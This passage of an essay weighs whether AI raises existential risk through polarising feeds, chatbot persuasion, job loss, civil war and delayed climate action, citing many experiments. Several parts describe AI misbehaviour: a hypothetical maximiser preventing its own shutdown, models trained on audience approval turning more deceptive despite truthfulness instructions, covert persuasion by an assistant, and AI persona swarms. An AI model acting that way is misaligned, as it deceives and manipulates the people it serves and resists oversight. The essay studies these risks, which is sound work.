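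In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's ranked feed or its chronological one, randomly assigned (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way did not shift back.

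The likely reason is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they began to follow and kept following. This could also explain some of the null results from 2020, since the users in those experiments had already spent years with ranked feeds. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it. X's ranking moved some people's political opinions to the right, which is worth worrying about, but it did not change affective polarisation, which is how much the two parties' supporters dislike each other.

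The longest experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a better feed could reduce that dislike. It changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, during and after the 2024 US election. Each participant got the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion and moved down insults and outrage; another inserted news from 95 outlets with differing politics. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, and lowered an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence, which is more relevant to civil war, did not change significantly.

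Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or 24 degrees in all. Their feeds reversed about a sixteenth of that. The growth also began well before Facebook existed, so recommender systems can't have caused all of it. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it changed the feeds of only scattered individuals. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists might start writing for the new ranking, and less hostile users might share less hostile posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that offers some support for this kind of build-up. Personalised ranking, combined with a reward for engagement, increased both the audience's polarisation and its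 consumption of extreme material. But nobody has run such a test on a whole platform.

There is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking can select hostile posts, and that these posts make people slightly more hostile. There is no good experimental evidence yet that switching from a chronological to a ranked feed makes people dislike the other party more. All of the field experiments took place in the United States, where most people had already sided with a party.

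### How far the comparison goes

The paperclip machine in the thought experiment ruins its own maker, whereas a social media company mostly gets what it wants from its feed. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, companies usually choose the measures their algorithms optimise in order to make money for themselves and their advertisers. If the feed also embitters politics, the harm falls on the public. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The standard example is pollution, which people don't regard as a problem of misaligned machines.

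Engagement algorithms can therefore fail in two ways. What users click on can differ from what they want, which resembles the paperclip case, and what they want can differ from what is good for everyone else. Milli and colleagues tried to correct the first problem by re-ranking each user's twenty or so tweets according to which ones the user had asked for. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but it contained about as much hostility towards the user's political opponents as before, because most of the hostility that disappeared was towards the user's own side. This suggests that a feed could give people exactly what they asked for and still divide them, although the test was rough because there were so few tweets to choose from.

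The two are also hard to correct for different reasons. The paperclip machine itself plans to stop people from switching it off. A recommender system makes no such plans, but it can be hard to reform because the company running it sells advertising and wants people to stay longer. That commercial obstacle may be smaller than it looks. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. Participants did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which a company would also have to consider.

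People can switch a feed off, too. Meta did so for thousands of users in 2020, and about a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed when it began. According to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source software that will let users of Bluesky, a rival to X, choose or create their own rankings. A feed's effects are harder to undo, as the people who went on following activists on X show. But a feed that has lasting effects on its users is very different from a machine that prevents anyone from stopping it.

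The two systems differ most in power. A recommender system chooses among posts that already exist, and its training gives it no means of acquiring money, computers or weapons. In the toy model, s has a ceiling because the software can't show anything more provocative than the most provocative post available, however strongly it favours provocation.

Language models raise that limit because they can write whatever would do best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model, playing twenty different people, compared pairs of messages, and they trained the two models on the winners. The models became more successful, but in nine out of ten cases they also produced more deceptive or otherwise harmful text, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. On social media, the share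 of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other.

This experiment is closer to the paperclip story than any feed is. Nobody asked the models to lie, but they lied more because lying helped win the audience. However, they took no steps to gain control of anything or to prevent the researchers from retraining them.

### What a shared fault implies

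Two failures can have the same cause and differ greatly in severity. A programmer who confuses pounds with kilograms may spoil a cake or crash an aircraft. Similarly, a badly chosen proxy might make a feed slightly more irritating or lead a superintelligence to kill everyone. Most of the difference comes from what the system can do and whether people can stop it, and recommender systems are far less dangerous on both counts. Even if engagement algorithms and the paperclip maximiser fail for the same reason, that alone is not a reason to call a divisive feed an existential catastrophe.

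The comparison lends some support to the case for worrying about AI takeover. That case depends partly on companies deploying capable software with the wrong goal, and social media companies have deployed software with a questionable goal to billions of people. They kept using it after critics had explained the problem, because it was profitable. But the case also depends on the software seeking and keeping power, and social media feeds provide no evidence of that.

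A shared fault can still be a good reason to research the two problems together. Vendrov and Nixon argue that recommender systems are a useful testing ground because they have billions of users, so engineers can quickly find out whether a method works. They guess that making recommender systems serve their users well would solve between 1 and 10 per cent of the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence, though they can imagine the figure being 0.1 or 90. The shared fault could also justify some shared rules, such as a duty to test for side effects before changing what a system maximises. That rule would make sense for a feed even if the worst the feed could do was make people slightly colder towards their neighbours.

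Vendrov and Nixon raise several objections to their own proposal. Companies may solve the problem anyway once doing so becomes profitable, in which case outside researchers would do more good elsewhere. Engineers could also use a control for reducing anger to increase it. The objection most relevant to takeover is that success might create false confidence. If feeds became visibly kind and trustworthy, people might hand more decisions to AI systems, and the methods that had worked on feeds might fail on much more capable systems.

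## From AI to political instability and civil war

A news feed that leaves people slightly colder towards the other party is still several steps away from causing a civil war, let alone an existential catastrophe. For AI to raise existential risk this way, it would first have to change what people believe or how they earn a living. Distrust and grievance would then have to grow, the state weaken, and armed groups start fighting. Finally, the fighting would have to raise the chance of an existential catastrophe. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. In the formula given earlier, the steps up to the outbreak of fighting determine AI's effect on the chance of war, and the last step is the war's effect on existential risk.

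### How far chatbots change minds

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of how much this matters. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The average combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4o, between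 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

The models were most persuasive when they gave people many facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to supply evidence worked 27 per cent better than simply telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. More facts also meant more mistakes. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The mistakes may have been a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, since telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more convincing. It is still unclear why chatbots persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that calls to action were associated with larger shifts in opinion, whereas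 explicit sources and numbers were not.

In the *Science* experiments, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A group that wanted to stir up unrest could therefore use such a model without depending on the few large companies that might otherwise keep this ability under control.

Support for a candidate seems harder to shift than opinions on a policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the rise lasted a month. By a realistic estimate, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

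Chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Their advantage seems to come from writing more: 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. A model limited to human message length and writing speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity, so the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers.

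All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them, which ordinary users have not. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested secret persuasion by a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for four weeks without interference. Over the next eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against the views of users in one group on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. That group's views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study shifted another group's views by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage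 point and the open argument by about 21.

The secret campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the app. But frequency was not the only problem, because users whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, despite having more than twice as many persuasive conversations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a real argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than a control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

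A company could push harder than this, but users may notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, openly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views on it, and they expect even smaller effects on issues that already divide voters.

All these experiments measured donations and opinions on policies and candidates. Changing someone's mind about basic income does not make them more likely to join a militia. It is still conjecture that AI persuasion makes people distrust the state or hate their opponents enough to raise the risk of civil war.

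AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced such belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots on false claims about elections. The chatbots consistently pushed back, though most could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). If people mostly take their suspicions to an ordinary chatbot, AI might make the public less paranoid.

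### Fake crowds and real elections

Propagandists can also use AI to imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Bostrom, 2025) warns of swarms of AI agents that pose as ordinary people and work together. In principle, one operator could run thousands of personas, each with its own history and manner. They could join online communities, adapt to replies and back one another up. Readers who see the same opinion from many apparently independent people may conclude that everyone holds it. The personas could also avoid the problem that defeated the secret campaign for and against basic income, because they would join existing political discussions.

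Operators have begun to use simpler versions. Ahmed reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them. Seven invented journalists are far fewer than a swarm, and publication does not show that readers believed the stories. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, extend the warning to Africa. Civil wars are far more common there than in Britain or the United States, which supply most of the participants in persuasion experiments.

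The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertising. They paid $187 million to promote it, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90 per cent of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) and *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (CNA, 2026) both concluded that the advertisements had made little difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI advertising can win an election by itself, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without it.

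*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election.

Experts who spoke to CNA thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. These would matter more for civil war than who won the election, but AI's contribution to them is hard to measure because American trust in government was already falling decades before chatbots existed. In the immediate aftermath, the results heightened tensions within political communities but did not set off disruptive activity, according to *After the Vote*, a report by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful online content.

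### Jobs, inequality and frustrated elites

AI could also destabilise a country by changing who earns what. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argues in *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when several pressures build up together. Ordinary people's wages fall behind the growth of the economy. The number of people with the money, education or ambition to expect a place in the elite outgrows the number of places. Meanwhile, the state runs up debts and loses the public's trust. The disappointed candidates for the elite are especially dangerous because they can give angry workers leaders, money and organisation. Turchin combines the pressures into an index:

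political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Because the terms are multiplied together, modest increases compound. If AI raised each term by 10 per cent, the index would rise by 33 per cent. But the index measures pressure and doesn't give a probability of war.

In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade, and American protests and political violence did increase. But this is only one success, and the theory is easy to adjust because researchers have to decide which statistics represent each pressure. There are too few well-documented periods of unrest to test those decisions properly.

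The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson explain in *Power and Progress* (2023) why AI might add to such pressures. In their account, new technology raises wages when it creates new tasks for workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Technology that merely replaces workers enriches its owners. For decades during Britain's Industrial Revolution, output grew while most workers' wages barely rose. Acemoglu and Johnson worry that companies are steering AI towards replacement and surveillance, and that the resulting inequality will weaken democracy. They also argue that companies and governments could steer it differently.

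There is good evidence from 1830 that machines can cause unrest. In the Captain Swing riots that year, English farm labourers burned barns and smashed the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, found that riots were much more likely in parishes with threshing machines. To check that the machines were responsible, they used differences in soil, since farmers gained most from the machines where the land suited wheat. The government suppressed the riots, which never came close to civil war. In modern Europe, the reaction has appeared in elections. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots gave more support to the radical right.

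It is not yet clear that AI is doing comparable damage to young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, the central bank's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment there has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada, according to a Head Topics report of November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

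If AI is responsible for the gap, it is hurting the group that Turchin worries about, young people who trained for office jobs and can't get them. But slower hiring is a much smaller shock than mass unemployment, and these employment studies don't measure whether the people affected have become angrier or more political. Governments could also reduce the harm through taxes and benefits, although that would be harder for a state already deep in debt.

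### From grievance to violence

The most careful evidence that online platforms can help turn hostility into attacks comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared more than 4,000 municipalities between 2015 and early 2017, when large numbers of refugees were arriving. They measured online hostility by the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. When such posts became more frequent, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used Facebook. This pattern largely disappeared during Facebook outages and local internet failures, which suggests that Facebook contributed to the attacks rather than merely reflecting local feeling.

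These attacks included arson and assault, but they were scattered crimes in a country whose police remained in control. The German study also measures the effect of access to Facebook, and can't separate the effect of its ranking algorithm from that of being able to post and share. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) found something similar in Russia, where the spread of the social network VK led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. In both countries, social media seems to have made existing hostility more dangerous.

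The violence in Myanmar was on a larger scale. In 2017 the army and its local helpers killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook was the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and it had carried hateful posts about the Rohingya for years, some from accounts secretly run by soldiers. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". The company admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), blaming Facebook's algorithms for promoting the posts.

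People clearly used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya. It is much less clear how much of the killing would have happened anyway, because there is no comparable case without Facebook. The army planned and led the campaign, and the authorities had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed.

Radio propaganda gives a rough idea of how large such an effect can be. In 1994 a Rwandan station called for the killing of the Tutsi minority, and hills blocked its signal in some villages but not others. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared the two groups of villages in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the genocide. Other researchers have disputed the figure. Even if it is right, the broadcasts had this effect while officials and militias were already organising the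 killing.

A civil war also requires a state too weak to stop it, and there is little evidence that AI weakens states. It may strengthen some. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Such surveillance might prevent a civil war, but it would also increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

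### How often civil wars begin

In 2025 the world had more armed conflicts than in any other year since records began in 1946. *UCDP* (2026), the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's annual count, lists 65 that involved at least one state. Eight were between states and 57 were within them. Thirteen killed at least 1,000 people in battle during the year, the threshold for a war. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people.

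This record is weak evidence that the spread of AI and social media leads to war. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) attributes the high death toll to the conflicts in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, all of which have causes much older than chatbots. The figures also count every conflict in progress, so the total rises when old wars continue or when a single country has several. Of the 35 countries affected, 19 had more than one.

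In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, about 2.3 a year. For a typical country, the chance of a new civil war was slightly under 2 per cent a year. They included only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people in total, whereas Uppsala's threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year gives a higher rate. Their period also ended before social media, so the average is only a starting point for estimating today's risk.

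Civil war is far more likely in poor countries than in rich ones. Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country poorer than 90 per cent of the others had an 18 per cent chance of a civil war within a decade. The chance was 11 per cent for a country of middling income and 1 per cent for one richer than 90 per cent of the others. They argued that poor states have weak police and armies, which allows small bands of rebels to survive. Once they had allowed for income, ethnic diversity and economic inequality predicted little. This weakens any argument that grievance leads directly to war, since many countries have angry citizens but no civil war. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, found better evidence that one grievance matters. Ethnic groups shut out of government are more likely to rebel, especially if they have recently lost power.

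*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) identified more than 80 per cent of outbreaks of instability two years ahead using only four predictors: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. The type of government most prone to instability, by far, was a partial democracy with factional politics, in which rival groups seek power only to benefit their own side. AI could do the most harm by making politics more factional, which might happen if a feed or a swarm deepened hostility between groups.

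Their success rate sounds more impressive than it is, because outbreaks are rare. Suppose 2 out of 100 countries will have an outbreak, and a model correctly flags 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. It will flag about 21 countries, fewer than two of which will have an outbreak.

Estimates of civil war risk in a rich but divided country depend heavily on the predictor used. Based on income alone, the United States has at most about a 1 per cent chance of civil war in a decade. The political scientist Barbara Walter, in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022), gives more weight to factional politics and partial democracy, and warns that the United States has moved towards both. She estimates the risk for countries with both at about 4 per cent a year, or roughly a third over a decade. Too few rich democracies have had civil wars to show which predictor is more accurate.

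If AI doubled the risk, it would add one percentage point to a 1 per cent risk, the smallest effect in the earlier table of invented numbers, and 33 points to a risk of one in three. Doubling is an arbitrary assumption, and research on feeds, chatbots and jobs hasn't come close to showing an effect that large.

### How a civil war could endanger everyone else

Nine states have nuclear weapons. A civil war in one of them could leave warheads with a faction nobody controls, or prompt a government that expects defeat to use them. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), a collection edited by Henry Sokolski and Bruno Tertrais, describes a real case of this danger. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle while a nuclear device was in the Algerian desert for a test. France detonated it before the revolt ended.

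The break-up of the Soviet Union was a much larger test. In August 1991 hardliners held President Mikhail Gorbachev in his villa in Crimea for three days and cut his communications, including the link he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. By the end of the year, a state with nearly 30,000 warheads no longer existed. More than 3,000 long-range warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, along with many short-range ones. Fighting broke out in several former republics, including Tajikistan, Georgia and Moldova, and later in Chechnya, inside Russia. Yet nobody used a nuclear weapon, and by the end of 1996 Russia had taken back all the warheads in other republics.

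This happened under fairly favourable conditions. The officers who guarded the warheads stayed under one command, Russia and Ukraine were not fighting each other, and the new governments wanted foreign recognition and aid. The United States also paid to secure and dismantle weapons. None of this would be likely if two halves of a nuclear-armed country's army were at war with each other. Nuclear material was less secure than the warheads. In 1994, Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. The Soviet Union had also run a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, many of whom lost their livelihoods. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are a larger existential risk than nuclear war.

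Some of the danger came decades later. Russia's war in Ukraine is partly a dispute over how the Soviet Union broke up, and it killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University. In *The Precipice Revisited*, his 2024 reassessment of the risks in his book, Ord judged that the invasion had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. The book had called a war between great powers in this decade "almost unthinkable". He also expected nuclear arsenals, which had shrunk since 1986, to grow again, noted that a major donor had withdrawn from work on preventing nuclear war, and concluded that "Nuclear risk is up." But he had originally rated the existential risk low because he knew of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how one would end civilisation permanently, though larger arsenals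 could change that.

Civil wars can also spread by drawing in other states. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008), in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, found that countries with civil wars are more likely to get into military disputes with other countries, often because outsiders support the rebels or the fighting crosses a border. During Syria's civil war, Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015, and American air strikes killed Russian mercenaries in 2018. Neither led to war between nuclear powers. Such incidents may be more dangerous now that conflicts between states are more common. Uppsala University counted two of these conflicts in 2023 and eight in 2025.

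A government fighting for survival is also badly placed to deal with other dangers. Between 2018 and 2020, an Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo killed more than 2,200 people even though doctors had an effective vaccine, partly because armed groups kept attacking clinics and health workers. Political division can do harm even without war. Ord observed that covid united people for only a few months before the response split along existing political lines.

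The effect on AI is harder to predict. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and a civil war in either country might end safety rules and tempt each side to deploy systems it could not control. It might equally delay dangerous systems by cutting off the electricity, chips and money that AI development needs, so nobody can be confident whether the effect would be good or bad. In Ord's 2020 estimates, unaligned AI accounts for more than half of all existential risk, so a civil war's effect on AI risk could outweigh its effect on the risk of nuclear war.

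No civil war has come near to ending civilisation. The Taiping Rebellion in China, from 1850 to 1864, may have been the deadliest. Common estimates put its deaths at 20 to 30 million, about 2 per cent of the people then alive. The Russian civil war killed millions, drew in foreign armies and established a one-party state that lasted some seventy years. Neither war permanently destroyed the country where it was fought, let alone humanity's potential.

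This record puts a limit on how dangerous a typical civil war can be. If each of the 127 wars that Fearon and Laitin counted had carried the same chance p of an existential catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹²⁷, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 2.3 per cent. The record therefore counts against an effect of four percentage points, the largest in the earlier table, but is not enough to distinguish an effect of one point from one of 0.1. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to study it if any of those wars had caused human extinction.

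Nearly all of the 127 wars also took place in countries without nuclear weapons. Russia, India and Pakistan have fought insurgents while nuclear-armed, but mostly far from the capital and without a split in the army. If, for example, only five past conflicts were comparable to a civil war that divided a nuclear-armed state, the same calculation would rule out only chances above 45 per cent.

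## From AI to delayed climate action

Extra carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, and most of the warming lasts for centuries, whereas a civil war may stay inside one country. AI could add to that warming in three ways. False or divisive content could weaken public support for climate policy. Political hostility could stop legislatures from passing climate laws, or lead the next government to repeal them. AI also uses a lot of electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and helps companies extract oil and gas. AI's effect on politics is much harder to measure than its electricity use, but it probably matters more, because a change of government in one large country can affect emissions more than all the world's data centres do.

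### False claims and public opinion

People who think scientists disagree about climate change are less likely to want action on it. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment with 755 Americans, some of whom saw a website about a debunked petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists denied that people were changing the climate. Those who saw the website thought that 63 per cent of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change, compared with 72 per cent in the control group. Their support for action was 5.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 in the control group. In a smaller experiment, all the participants had seen the true figure of 97 per cent a week earlier. The gap in support was about as large but could have been due to chance.

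The petition is much older than ChatGPT. AI makes this problem worse only if it produces more falsehoods, or more convincing ones, than people would have produced anyway. The available counts don't show whether it does. Before the United Nations climate summit of November 2025, campaigners found that falsehoods about it had risen by 267 per cent, to more than 14,000 examples, according to AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025). One was a video supposedly showing massive flooding in the host city, but the total also includes falsehoods that people wrote themselves. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which covered only AI-made material, found a single item about climate policy, an invented ban on taking more than two flights a year.

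Politicians and companies can spread climate falsehoods without AI. Climate falsehoods in French media tripled in the first eight months of 2025, and a campaigner who helped count them told DW that Donald Trump's return to power had set off the rise. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* quotes a 2022 report in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, blamed "vested economic and political interests" for organising and financing misinformation in the United States.

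Chatbots can persuade people of many political positions, so somebody could build one to argue against climate policy. Most of the climate experiments have tested chatbots that argue the other side. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change, such as a belief that its causes are natural, and had a language model address it. The conversations substantially weakened these reservations, while a standard message about the scientific consensus did not. The conversations also made people more willing to make sacrifices and give to a climate charity, and 35 to 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. But the effect on general attitudes to climate change was small.

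Hornsey and colleagues got weaker results with committed sceptics in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*. Short conversations with ChatGPT made 949 sceptics slightly less sure of their views. In a second experiment, with 333 people, support for climate policy also rose modestly. The drop in scepticism did not last, and doubling the length of the conversation made no difference.

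People who already worry about the climate have less room to change. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, gave some of 1,201 concerned Americans a chatbot with information on how much carbon different actions save. The chatbot made them more willing than people who had searched the web to take actions that save a lot of carbon, but support for climate policy was about 85 out of 100 in every group, including the one that got no help.

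Other uses of AI by climate campaigners have failed or backfired. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that letters to American parents, written by AI as if from the future, increased empathy with people living in 2050 but did not detectably change policy support or donations. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 people, in which lifelike pictures of disasters stirred emotion but made people trust the sender less. When viewers suspected that an unlabelled picture came from AI, they became less willing to make sacrifices for the climate.

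These effects are all modest, and some would help climate action while others would delay it. The net effect will depend on who uses the tools and how many people they reach, and laboratory experiments can't show either.

### Deadlock and reversal

A country can fail to act on climate change even if most of its voters want action. In the United States Senate, most bills need 60 votes out of 100, so a party with 41 seats can block them. If feeds or chatbots make voters more hostile to the other party, senators who compromise have more reason to fear a challenger from their own party.

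American climate politics was deadlocked before AI could have had much effect on it. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did not pass a large climate law until 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. In 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it. Partisan hostility can therefore be a problem even when it doesn't cause deadlock, because a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election.

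The research company Rhodium Group has estimated how much such reversals add to emissions. Its *Taking Stock 2024* projected that by 2035 American emissions would be 38 to 56 per cent below their 2005 level. A year later, after the change of government, the company projected a fall of only 26 to 35 per cent. The United States emitted about 6.6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2005, after allowing for what its forests absorbed, so the difference is roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year. Policy was the main change between the two projections, but part of the difference comes from Rhodium's updated assumptions about costs and demand.

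There doesn't seem to be any direct measurement of how much AI has contributed to this. The 2023 experiment on X found that its ranked feed moved some users towards conservative positions, and a small shift could change the result of a close election. That is still far from showing that recommender systems changed who won an election or caused a law to be repealed. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* also cites research showing that ideology strongly predicts what people think about the climate, though less so in some contexts. American parties had moved apart on the issue long before people got their news from feeds.

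Deadlock in democracies also affects only part of the world's emissions. China, which emits nearly a third of all carbon dioxide, has no opposition party to block its energy policy. Governments may cut emissions for reasons unrelated to climate politics. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the United Nations summit of November 2026 failed to adopt a target for electrification, but many countries were electrifying anyway because the Hormuz crisis had made imported oil and gas look unsafe.

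### Electricity, oil and gas

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. That was 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects the world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours by then, so data centres would account for about 3 per cent.

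Much of this electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as email and video. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows consumption tripling between 2025 and 2030 in data centres designed for AI and growing by 40 per cent in the others. If total consumption rises from 485 terawatt-hours to the 950 that the IEA projected for 2030 earlier in the year, these growth rates imply that the AI centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly a third of the total and 0.6 per cent of the world's electricity.

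Data centres' share of emissions is smaller. Their electricity produced about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5 per cent of emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that this will rise to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 per cent of the power sector's emissions. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put the figure at 500 million tonnes if companies adopt AI quickly.

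Some of the growth may come from gas. American developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection plan to build 47 gigawatts of gas power on their own sites, but only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be supplying data centres by 2030. If 27 gigawatts ran at full power all year, they would emit around 100 million tonnes of CO2. Real emissions would be lower, because sites need spare capacity that often stands idle.

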